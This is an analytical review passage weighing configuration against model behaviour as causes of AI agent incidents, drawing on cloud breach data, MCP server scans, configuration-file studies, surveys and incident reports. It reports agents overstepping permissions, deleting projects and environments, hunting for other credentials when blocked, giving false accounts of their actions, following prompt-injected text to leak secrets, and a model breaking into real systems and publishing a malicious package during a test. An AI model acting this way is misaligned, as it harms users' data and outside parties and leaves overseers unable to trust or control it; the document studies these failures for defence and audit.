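Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) argue in *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* that software developers should take an active part in preventing configuration errors, even though most of these errors look like the customer's mistake because the customer chose the setting. Their tool, SPEX, infers from a program's source code what each setting requires, such as a number within a certain range. It then tests how the program reacts to settings that break these requirements.

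In one commercial storage system and six open-source server programs, SPEX found 743 cases in which the program crashed, hung or failed silently instead of rejecting a bad configuration value and explaining the problem. The web proxy Squid, for example, treated anything other than "on" as "off" for some settings, so an administrator who typed "yes" turned the feature off without any warning. Developers confirmed or fixed 364 of the cases after Xu, Zhang and colleagues reported them.

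This study shows that developers can make an error less likely for everyone who uses their software. It covered system failures rather than break-ins, so it doesn't show what proportion of breaches vendors could prevent.

The American agencies NSA and CISA reached a similar view from their simulated attacks, defensive assessments and responses to real incidents. They put default software configurations first on their list. Many of the assessments took place on Microsoft Windows networks, so the list is a better guide to office networks than to the cloud. When CISA (2023) announced the list, it said that the weaknesses were systemic and affected even organisations with mature security. It urged manufacturers to build in more protection so that customers would have less to do. If well-run organisations keep making the same mistakes, telling administrators to be more careful probably won't be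 enough.

### What safer defaults changed

Cloud vendors have since changed several of the settings involved in these breaches. In November 2019 AWS released a new version of its metadata service, which requires a program to obtain a token before it can ask for credentials. The program must get the token with a type of request that most misconfigured firewalls don't pass on, which would probably have blocked the second step of the Capital One attack. But AWS kept the old version available, so customers had to turn it off to get the full benefit. Since April 2023 AWS has also blocked public access to new buckets by default, though older buckets kept their existing settings.

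The effect of such changes on breaches is harder to establish. On Google's platform, misconfiguration fell from 29.4% of break-ins in the first half of 2025 to 21% in the second. Google Cloud suggests that its safer defaults and stronger protection of credentials are "potentially" why attackers turned to software flaws. But software flaws rose from 2.9% to 44.5% of break-ins over the same period, and an increase that large can shrink misconfiguration's share even if the number of misconfiguration cases stays the same. Among break-ins that did not exploit a software flaw, misconfiguration rose from about 30% to about 38%. Google doesn't publish the number of incidents, so it's unclear whether misconfiguration became rarer.

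The previous edition of Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* offers slightly better evidence. It reported a 4.9% decrease in access through misconfiguration between late 2024 and early 2025, before the surge in software flaws. But a change over one half-year could have many causes.

Verizon's figures can similarly mislead, because a fall in the percentage of breaches caused by errors doesn't necessarily mean that errors caused fewer breaches. The percentage was 25% in Verizon's 2024 report, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, but Verizon says that errors caused breaches slightly more often in the latest year than in the year before. The percentage fell partly because Verizon had begun collecting bulk data on extortion campaigns, which added thousands of breaches of other kinds.

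A direct check of settings avoids this problem. Verizon reports that 37% of organisations in one dataset had an administrator account without multifactor authentication on a cloud infrastructure service, but only 14% had one on the data platform Snowflake. Criminals had recently used stolen passwords to break into many Snowflake customers' accounts, and Verizon believes that most customers responded to the news. The publicity plausibly improved the settings, but Verizon compared the services at one point in time rather than before and after the attacks.

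### How far the analogy with agents goes

Like the role of Capital One's firewall, the fictional ticket agent's cloud role can reach data that its job doesn't require. An auditor can examine either role by listing everything its credential can reach and comparing the list with the role's purpose. Agents also run on the same cloud accounts as other software, so they inherit permissions that organisations take months to correct. Verizon advises paying special attention to the accounts that machines use, partly because agents are likely to rely on them.

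The lesson about defaults also applies to agent deployments. A harness that by default asks for approval before running destructive commands works much like AWS's default block on public buckets.

The analogy fails in how an excessive permission leads to harm. Capital One's firewall performed the same few operations every day, and its extra permissions did no harm until Thompson found them. An agent, by contrast, chooses its own actions, so it may use an unnecessary permission in the course of ordinary work. The ticket agent's accident could happen without an attacker or a server exposed to the internet.

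Authentication also protects an agent less well than it protects a server. Strong authentication can keep unauthorised users out of a server, but prompt injection reaches an agent that has already logged in with valid credentials. Mandiant (2026) warns that a single poisoned data source can let an attacker explore a company's network through a trusted agent. The cloud provider would then see an authorised account making requests that its role allows.

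An agent can also react to a barrier. Ordinary software usually reports an error or retries when a cloud provider refuses its request. An agent might report the problem to a person or search the computer for another credential that works, depending largely on the model. The model can also provide protection that a firewall can't. A careful model might flag a request for a list of 700 storage buckets during a discount code repair, whereas Capital One's server carried out the command.

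For these reasons, the cloud percentages are not a sound basis for estimating how much harm from agents is due to configuration. Breach figures would also leave out some of that harm. Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, so if the ticket agent deleted every customer's orders, Verizon could record a security incident but not a breach.

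## Scans and surveys of deployed agents

Cloud breach records mostly describe systems without agents. To learn how people set up agents today, researchers scan the internet for the servers that agents use, read configuration files that programmers have published, and ask companies about their practices.

### Microsoft's figures and the Mage AI default

In May 2026 Microsoft published findings from Defender for Cloud, which monitors customers' cloud systems for security problems. The findings concern what Microsoft calls exploitable misconfigurations, in which a service is reachable from the internet with weak or missing authentication. Microsoft reports that more than half of successful attacks on cloud-native workloads (programs built to run on cloud platforms) stem from misconfigurations. It also reports that 15% of remote MCP servers are "severely insecure" and let anyone reach sensitive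 internal data and operations without logging in.

Microsoft doesn't disclose how many attacks or servers these percentages are based on, or what period they cover. The first figure includes all kinds of cloud programs, so it isn't an estimate for agents. That figure is plausible, since a broad definition of misconfiguration also covers just over half of the break-ins on Google's platform. But Microsoft sells a product that detects these problems, and outsiders can't check the numbers.

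The individual cases in Microsoft's report are more informative. One concerns Mage AI, an open-source platform for building and running data and AI pipelines. Many companies run such software on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a group of servers called a cluster. Mage AI had an official installation package for Kubernetes, and an administrator who accepted its default settings got the following:

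- The application had a public internet address and answered on port 6789.
- Authentication was off, so anyone who found the address could open the web interface.
- The web interface included a feature for running shell commands.
- The commands ran under a service account, a credential that Kubernetes gives to a program. This account had roles that amounted to full control of the cluster.

Attackers exploited installations with these settings. They didn't have to steal a password or find a programming error, because the default settings did not require authentication. After Microsoft reported the problem, Mage AI turned authentication on by default. Microsoft mentions no change to the public address or the service account, so an auditor who finds Mage AI in a deployment should still check both.

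The attack didn't depend on a language model, so testing a model could not have revealed the problem. It also seems unfair to blame the customers, who had merely kept the configuration the vendor chose, although Microsoft describes exploitable misconfigurations as users' choices.

Two other products, kagent and Microsoft's AutoGen Studio, have no authentication by default, but strangers can reach them only if a customer makes the mistake of exposing them to the internet. kagent is an open-source framework for agents that help run Kubernetes clusters. If a company exposes it, a stranger can ask its agents to start highly privileged programs or reveal the keys to the company's AI services. A careful model might refuse some of these requests, but without a login it can't distinguish a stranger's requests from the administrator's.

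### How many MCP servers are open to strangers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method in enough detail for others to repeat it. The team searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and found 28,715 addresses that showed signs of MCP. Their program then sent each address the message that opens an MCP session and received valid answers from 7,973 servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server.

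Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (41%) let any client use their tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of these open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one belonged to a company's customer management system and was meant for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. Zhou and colleagues don't give the size of the sample, so readers can't estimate how many of the 3,233 servers exposed something valuable.

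Servers that require a login can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard way for a user to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. All 119 had at least one flaw. On 114 of them, anyone could register a new client program and choose where the server would send that program's access codes. An attacker could register their own address and trick a user into clicking a login link. Once the user approved the request, the server would send the code to the attacker. This flaw is probably less common among OAuth servers in general, because the researchers tested only servers that allow automatic registration, and fewer than half of the OAuth servers they found appeared to allow it.

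Padilla (2026) reports in *Exposed by Design* that 91.8% of the 414 servers he tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth. This much higher figure measures something different, since some of these servers use another credential, such as a fixed key. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers whose tools required no credential at all, he found 106 out of 464, or 23%.

| | What counts | Share | Denominator |
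|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Servers that give strangers access to sensitive internal data and operations | 15% | Remote MCP servers, number undisclosed |
| Padilla | Servers whose tools need no credential | 23% | 464 servers found on July 21 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Servers whose tools need no authentication | 41% | 7,973 live servers |
| Padilla | Servers without OAuth | 92% | 414 tested servers |

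These percentages don't contradict one another. Zhou and colleagues would count an open demonstration server with no private data, but Microsoft presumably would not. Padilla and Zhou also searched different sources, and neither could see servers on private networks.

The number of open servers is as uncertain as the percentage. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that on April 28, 2026, anyone could reach 12,520 MCP services without logging in. Eight days later the number had passed 21,000. Censys had begun looking for MCP only on April 24, so much of this increase may have come from finding existing servers rather than from new ones. About 43% of the services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other service. One family of 319 services used the same tools under names for different local areas, so a single developer's decision can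 add hundreds of services to the count.

Censys found 687 services that advertised control over a computer, and about 90 had a tool with a name like "run_command". Censys did not try to run any of these tools. Some may be dummies, and others may require a credential when a client tries to use them. One server was named "prod-corp-mcp-server" and offered what looked like a company's database settings and secret keys. Censys concluded that it was most likely a honeypot (a decoy that researchers set up to attract attackers) or a test with made-up data.

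Many servers also disappear quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla found on July 21, 193 (42%) no longer responded three days later, though some may have been offline only briefly. Still, a one-day count probably misses many servers that were open at some point during the month, and it doesn't show how long each one was exposed.

*Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys also counted almost 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI-related products in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. They included more than 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their personal accounts. A reachable panel isn't necessarily open, since most of the 21,639 panels counted in January by Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* still required a secret token.

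Researchers disagree about whether OpenClaw's users or its developers are responsible for this exposure. According to Censys, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so users must have changed something to expose it. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that researchers at the security company SecurityScorecard found that OpenClaw accepts connections from any network unless the user restricts it. The default may have differed between versions or installation methods, so an auditor would have to check the installed copy.

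### What published configuration files contain

Internet scans can't find agents that run only on a programmer's computer. But programmers often keep an agent's settings in the same folder as their code, and some publish that folder as a repository on GitHub. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,171 public repositories with a scanner for risky or faulty agent settings.

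The researchers found 9,295 candidate repositories through GitHub topic labels, project descriptions that mention agent configuration files, thirty public lists of agent tools, and plugin marketplaces. They removed 3,065 with no agent components, 1,633 that contained only written instructions, 1,322 with too few components, and another 104 that were mostly duplicates. This left 2,660 setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, and 511 collections of skills (reusable instructions for agents, sometimes with scripts). The search method favours people who advertise their agent tools, and private company configurations may look different.

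Of the 2,660 setups, 409 (15.4%) had at least one of these security exposures:

- 260 setups loaded an MCP tool package without specifying a version, like the fictional ticket agent. Only 1,063 setups configured MCP at all, and the share among those was 24.5%.
- 101 setups included a skill that approved broad use of tools in advance.
- 67 setups had settings that approved any shell command in advance, or broad use of a program that can run other code. For example, one such setting lets an agent run any Python program without asking.

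The share of setups flagged depends heavily on which problems count. Kapner and colleagues started with 31 rules, which flagged 25.5% of setups, and kept six that had enough findings and held up well in their checks. Three of the six concern security and flagged the 15.4% of setups. The other three concern missing or badly formatted information, such as an agent without a description, and raise the share to 17.9%.

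Kapner and colleagues distinguish three layers of evidence about a setting:

1. A file declares the setting.
2. The client, meaning the program that reads the file, gives the setting the meaning that the researchers assume.
3. A real deployment uses the setting.

If the ticket agent's company had published its configuration, a scanner could find the line that grants unrestricted shell access, and the harness's documentation could confirm that this line lets commands run without approval. But the engineer might start the agent with a different file, or a company-wide policy might override this one. Kapner and colleagues scanned published configurations and used documentation to determine what the settings do. They didn't measure which settings were in effect when agents ran, so the 15.4% is a share of published setups, not of agents in use.

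The second layer also caused an error. The command "find" searches for files, but it has an option that runs another program on every file it finds. The scanner therefore treated advance approval of "find" as permission to run anything. According to the documentation for Claude Code, such an approval doesn't cover the options that run programs or delete files. The program the researchers had written to check the scanner's findings contained the same mistake. Correcting it removed 62 findings.

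The correction had little effect on the totals, since only 15 setups had been flagged for this reason alone. The two programs had agreed in 98.7% of the cases that could be decided, but this is only limited evidence that the scanner was right, because the same team wrote both and could easily have built the same wrong assumption about Claude Code into each. Correct assumptions can also go out of date. For example, one Claude Code setting that skips permission checks stopped working in project files in version 2.1.257, so a file that is dangerous with an earlier version can be harmless with a later one.

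Scanning files is also a poor way to find dangerous combinations of settings. Kapner and colleagues tried a rule that looked for cases where one component could read a secret and another could send it over the network. It flagged six repositories, and all six were false alarms. In five of them, the agent was using a key to log in to the service that had issued it. Nobody has measured how many real problems the scanner misses. It would not have found the ticket agent's cloud role, for instance, because that role isn't stored in the repository.

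### Isolation and logging in agent harnesses

An operator's choices also depend on what the harness offers. Wei recorded how 70 agent projects, from a list fixed in March 2026, separate an agent's commands from the rest of the computer:

| Isolation | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| None: commands run directly on the computer | 17% |
| A separate process | 45% |
| A container, which has its own files and restricted network access | 31% |
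| A WebAssembly sandbox, which grants capabilities one at a time | 7% |

A separate process can stop a crash from spreading, but it can usually read and delete the same files as the person who started it. So without further limits, 62% of these projects would do little to stop a destructive command on the computer itself. Even a container wouldn't have protected the ticket agent's live database, because the agent needs its cloud credential inside the container to do its job, and the cloud provider would accept a request from there to delete the database.

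Logging is weaker still. Wei found that 40% of the projects kept no record of security events and another 35% kept only simple text logs. Only 5% had logs that would show whether someone had altered them. If an agent with one of the weaker harnesses deleted something important, its operator might struggle to find out what had happened.

Wei's team used AI agents to help search the source code, and people made the final judgements. A second review of 15 projects initially matched 94% of the entries. Some of Wei's other statistics can't be right. For example, he reports that 89% of projects combine container isolation with structured safety controls, although only 31% use containers. The simple shares in the table are more credible, but they give a small research tool the same weight as a product with millions of users. They also describe what a harness can do, but an operator may have turned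 the protection off.

### What companies report about their own agents

Surveys can cover private deployments that outside scans cannot reach. Cequence, a company that sells security products for agents, published one with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates in September 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* that the survey covered 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. All the organisations were deploying or evaluating agents, so some may not have had any in regular use.

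In this survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. But only 33% said that they gave agents least-privilege access, the minimum a task requires. At least 61% were therefore confident without following the practice that would best justify their confidence. Some of them may still be right, because a permanent permission isn't always excessive. Nobody compared the answers with the agents' actual permissions, so the survey can't show whether they are.

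TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* adds that 65% of the organisations reported an agent acting outside its intended scope. Of those, 29% reported a measurable effect on the business, which is about 19% of the whole sample. About 46% of the whole sample had seen an agent overstep without a measurable effect. This suggests that excessive access often does no harm, although companies may not notice all the harm that occurs.

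A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance suggests that agents overstep even more often. Only 8% of respondents said that AI agents never exceed their intended permissions, so up to 92% have agents that sometimes do, though some may not have known. The figure in Cequence's survey was 65%. The two surveys had different respondents and worded the question differently, so it's hard to say how much of the gap is due to the wording.

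A question's wording can greatly affect the answers, even within one survey. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a poll of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Self-report is weaker evidence than an inspection mainly because respondents may not know the answer. The engineer who set up the ticket agent could honestly have said that it had no access to the live database, since none was listed in the harness settings. A security leader several levels above the engineer would know even less. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unapproved agents. Only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, so many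 may be unable to report those threats accurately.

The sponsors' interests are another reason for doubt. Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents, paid for a separate survey that the Cloud Security Alliance conducted in January 2026, and helped write the questions. The survey received 228 responses from IT and security professionals, and its headline finding was that more than two thirds of organisations can't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Both Cequence and Aembit benefit if companies worry about their agents, and a sponsor can influence which questions a survey asks and which answers get publicity. The answers may still be accurate, but a survey would be much more convincing if researchers also inspected the permissions of a random sample of the respondents' agents.

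### How common the problems are and how much harm they do

The scans show that some risky settings are common where researchers can observe them. Thousands of MCP servers accept connections from anyone, and about a quarter of the published setups that use MCP load a tool without a fixed version. Auditors therefore have enough reason to check every deployment for both problems, but these findings can't be used to estimate how many company deployments have them. Padilla notes that MCP servers running locally, which no internet scan can reach, may make up most of the total.

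An exposed server does harm only if it leads to something valuable, its tools work, and somebody abuses them. The demonstration servers don't lead to anything valuable, and the dummy tools don't work. It's much harder to find out how often attackers abuse the other servers. Microsoft confirms that attackers exploited the Mage AI default but doesn't say how many installations they entered or what they took. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed OpenClaw installations to earlier breaches, compared with 28,663 internet addresses that had exposed control panels. But a breach at the same address could have happened through other software, possibly before anyone installed OpenClaw.

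Better evidence would come from following exposed deployments and similar unexposed ones for several months and comparing their losses. The study would also have to record which models the agents used. The scans rarely include this information, so they can't show whether a careful model makes a risky setting less harmful.

Exposure counts also leave out accidents like the ticket agent's, which involve no outsider and no server that an internet scan could find.

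A fall in the number of open MCP servers might not mean less harm. If most of these servers are demonstrations, their owners could shut down half of all open servers without protecting any private data, while a server with 5,000 customer records stayed online.

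## Incident reports and what they blame

Researchers also study incident reports, which can cover accidents that scans miss. These reports usually name a cause, but the person naming it may be a user who lost files or someone at the company that sells the agent. A researcher who compiles statistics from hundreds of these reports also has to decide which causes to count.

### 290 reports of agents misusing files

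*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies 290 public reports about agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Most (205) are GitHub issues, which are messages that users post to a product's maintainers.

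Zhong and colleagues assigned each report every cause that applied. The model contributed to the incident in 168 reports (58%), the harness in 218 (75%) and the user's review of the agent's requests in 105 (36%). The table lists the main causes within each group, and these causes also overlap.

| Group | Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The action didn't match what the user wanted | 130 | An agent that was supposed to delete only its own files deleted all the project's code |
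| Model | The model didn't follow an instruction | 56 | A user's rule dropped out of a long conversation |
| Model | Prompt injection | 21 | Text on a web page led an agent to leak secrets |
| Harness | A guardrail failed | 147 | A restriction covered the harness's own file tools but not shell commands |
| Harness | The access policy was too rigid | 130 | An agent could write to every file in a project, including one with credentials |
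| User | The user approved everything in advance | 80 | A user wanted to avoid hundreds of requests per session |
| User | The approval request was uninformative | 31 | A request named a script but not what the script would do |

The three percentages add up to 169%, and at least 96 reports (168 + 218 − 290) must involve both the model and the harness. In one case, a Cursor user turned off the protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A protection that allowed some deletions, a more cautious user, or a more accurate model might each have prevented this.

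Zhong and colleagues don't count configuration separately. It falls under both the harness and the user, so the harness's 75% is not the share due to configuration. Some guardrail failures in the harness group are design faults that an operator can't correct with a setting. For example, many harnesses judge a shell command by its wording, although the same words can have different effects on different computers. Approving everything in advance is a setting, but the study counts it under the user.

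The boundary between model and harness is debatable too. In 28 reports, the agent broke an instruction because the harness had dropped it when shortening a long conversation. Zhong and colleagues count these cases under the model, but note that a better model alone can't solve the problem. Someone else could reasonably count them under the harness.

The mix of reports probably biases the results toward blaming the harness. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without a demonstrated effect. Users can report a gap in a guardrail before any model makes a mistake, so the reports of weaknesses probably add more to the harness's count than to the model's. GitHub issues also go to the harness's maintainers, so users have reason to stress what the harness should have prevented.

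The labels depend partly on judgement. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define the causes, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. They also designed a filesystem that can show, block and undo an agent's changes, so they had an interest in problems that it can solve. This doesn't make their labels wrong, but a team that trains models might have divided the causes differently.

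The study gives a good reason not to rely on an agent's own explanation. In 68% of the cases where a report of an incident or attack showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. It gave a false account in 11%, and recognised the harm and apologised in only 21%. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user couldn't recover everything, so backups are important whatever the cause.

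### What the Agent Incident Registry leaves unknown

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of agents and harm. The researchers searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories and press reports, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. Each record has a source they could open and a quotation as evidence of the event.

Most of these records (285) describe a weakness that somebody demonstrated or disclosed, and only five of those involved real harm. Another 110 describe attacks or attempted attacks in the wild. The remaining 92 describe accidental failures, with no adversary, and 87 of those did real harm.

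Only some of the 92 cases from the registry are accidents with language-model agents. In 44 of them, the system that acted wasn't generative AI, and nearly all of these systems were autonomous physical machines. In another 10, the AI system didn't take the action itself. That leaves 38 failures in which a generative AI system acted, 34 of them with real harm. These are enough to show that agents can do damage without an attacker, but they are a small sample for comparing causes.

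Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period. The number of records also depends on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm, but this share rises to 31% without the largest source and to 40% without the ten largest. A campaign with thousands of victims and an accident with one victim each count as one record.

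They also decline to estimate how well controls such as approvals work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources have no information on how any control performed, and people seldom publish a report when a control succeeds.

A simple comparison from the same 336 records shows how misleading such an estimate could be. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records about agents that needed approval for important actions, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap mostly reflects where the records came from rather than the effect of approval. Of the 25 records about agents with approval, 23 came from demonstrations and disclosed weaknesses, which rarely involve real harm whatever the settings. More than half of the records about fully autonomous agents came from attacks and accidents.

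The registry includes a field for the agent's access to tools, but the value is unknown in all 487 records. Researchers therefore can't use the registry to test whether agents with broad permissions do more harm than agents with narrow ones.

Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, which is that they work for a company that sells security products for agents. A high failure rate would have been good publicity for those products, so their refusal to publish one makes them more credible.

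### Amazon and the Financial Times on the AWS outage

In December 2025 a disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending on Amazon's cloud. Two months later the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make some changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China.

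In a published reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that the company received no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts could both be accurate. Amazon explains that the deletion was possible because the role allowed it, while the newspaper's sources explain why anything tried to delete the environment. In its published reply, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to do so. If both accounts are accurate, the outage required both the broad role and the agent's decision.

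Amazon also argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual action. The role would have given a person the same power, but that doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to use it. An engineer with the same role and task might have made a small repair and left the environment alone.

Amazon's explanation also leaves out why Kiro's authorisation requests didn't prevent the deletion. The company says Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action, and a broad role wouldn't normally turn off these requests. Perhaps somebody had disabled them, or approved the deletion without understanding it. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits the first possibility better. If the requests were disabled, the deployment had at least two relevant settings, and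 narrowing the role would have corrected only one.

Each side has reasons to prefer its own account. Amazon sells subscriptions to Kiro, and its leaders had set a goal for 80% of employees to use it weekly. Blaming the agent would have hurt sales and made the goal look reckless. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and employees who resented the pressure to use Kiro might have been inclined to blame it. An AI that deletes things also makes a more striking news story than a badly defined role.

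In most deployments, the agent's vendor, the cloud provider and the operator are separate companies. Amazon was all three here, so the "user" in "user error" was one of its own engineers. This makes "not AI" less informative than it might be elsewhere, because Amazon was responsible for the role, the agent and the decision to use them together.

Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, among other safeguards. The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The requirement would be sensible under either account, so it doesn't show which one is right.

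A record of the session might settle the matter, but Amazon's reply doesn't include one. Wang and colleagues built an offline version of the incident as a cloud task, and no model they tested repeated the deletion. They explain that the public reports describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it. Their result therefore doesn't refute the newspaper's account.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

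Anthropic published three accounts of the cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration left its models connected to the internet and they broke into real systems. The model's task in these tests was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside partner had built the test machines.

The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on July 30. It followed a review of 141,006 test runs and described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic reasoned that the models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise because the instructions described a simulation without internet access. It also admitted that the instructions hadn't limited where the models could search.

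A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two problems in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it continue. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

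On September 9 Anthropic added a fourth incident and judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It said its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because it had based them only on what the models had written. The open internet connection was the same in all three accounts, but Anthropic's evidence about the models had changed.

The most serious behaviour came from Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to access a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

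Anthropic tested whether this belief explained the behaviour. It first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but it interpreted the evidence differently while pursuing its task.

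Anthropic then returned to points in the conversation just before harmful actions, edited the evidence and let the model continue. At one such point, adding stronger signs of a real system made the model say its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the connection led to the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

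If the model had acted only because it was honestly mistaken about its surroundings, better evidence should have changed its actions more than it did. But the experiments have limits. Another AI model simulated some of the responses, and AI graders classified many of the results. Restarting from the middle of a conversation also preserves what the model had already done, which may make it more likely to continue.

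In the other incidents, the older model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued after recognising a real target. It assumed that the exercise included this company, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The newer model, an internal research model, stopped. In July Anthropic had treated this as a hopeful sign about newer models, but when Anthropic reran the situation, the model continued the attack in most runs, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

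The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to abandon its task. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, notes that the command for stopping failed because of a misconfiguration and that the model tried to give up seven more times. It still went on to break into outside systems. The configuration gave the model access it shouldn't have had and removed its way to stop.

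Anthropic still believes that isolating the test machines as intended would have prevented all four incidents, and this is probably right. That belief is compatible with its harsher judgement of the models, because better models would have prevented some of the incidents even without isolation. In a simulated test with similar features, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

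Isolation also doesn't help when a task requires the internet. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test too. An auditor who blamed only the open connection in Anthropic's tests could not explain this case. Many ordinary agents need internet access for their work, so their operators have to know how the model behaves with it.

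Anthropic's interests deserve the same scrutiny as Amazon's. In its July account, Anthropic put most of the blame on the test setup and compared the incidents favourably with one at OpenAI. The September account is more damaging to Anthropic's main product, which makes its criticism of the models more believable. But the company also cites the incidents in support of a coordinated slowdown in AI development, and it chose which experiments to run. It has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, with access to the transcripts and employees.

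### How a rule for choosing one cause changes the result

Someone cataloguing these tests from Anthropic's own words would probably have recorded a configuration failure in early August, but could have recorded a model failure by mid-September. Lu and Bengio, who cite the July account, use the tests to illustrate several kinds of failure. They classify each as a problem of the system or of both system and model, never of the model alone.

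Even when the facts of an incident are settled, the recorded cause depends on the rule for choosing it. Wang and colleagues assign each incident in their catalogue a single root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. They use the label "wrong target" when an agent acts on the wrong database, file or recipient. They use "unchecked authority" only when no other label fits and an agent has taken a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require.

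Under this rule, the ticket agent's accident would count as "wrong target", because the agent ran its tests against the live database. The statistics would omit the broad cloud role, although a narrower role would have prevented the loss, so a reader would probably attribute the accident to the model. If a hundred companies had the same accident, this rule would produce a hundred apparent model failures, while a rule that named the missing barrier would count them all as configuration failures.

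The table applies three possible rules to the ticket agent and the two disputed cases. The entries are illustrations, not labels the researchers assigned.

| Rule | Ticket agent | AWS outage | Mythos 5 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the cause closest to the agent's decision | The agent acted on the wrong database | Unclear without a record of the session | The model went beyond its task |
| Name the missing barrier | The cloud role was too broad | The engineer's role was too broad | The machines had internet access |
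| Name every known contributor | Model, role and forgotten settings file | Role, approvals and perhaps the model | Model, open connection and vague instructions |

Wang and colleagues chose their rule because they wanted to rebuild incidents and see whether agents would make the same decision again, which required labels that describe the decision. For the same reason, they left out incidents in which the vendor's own infrastructure caused the harm. Their labels suit that purpose, but anyone who uses them to estimate the share of accidents due to configuration will underestimate it.

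The missing-barrier rule has the opposite bias, because with hindsight an investigator can always name a barrier that should have been there. Naming every contributor avoids both biases, but it produces overlapping counts like those of Zhong and colleagues, which don't rank the causes.

Coders can also disagree when they use the same rule. Wang and colleagues had another AI model relabel 72 incidents with real-world harm, using the same definitions and without seeing the first labels. It chose a different root cause for 17 of them, almost a quarter. A difference of a few percentage points between the shares of two causes therefore means little.

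To avoid choosing a single cause, Bouke proposes dividing the chance of a harmful breach into two factors: how likely the agent is to attempt something outside its permitted scope, and how likely the environment is to let the attempt succeed. Multiplying them gives the chance of a breach, so halving either factor halves the risk. He cautions that an agent may attempt different things in different environments, so the factors aren't purely properties of the agent and the environment.

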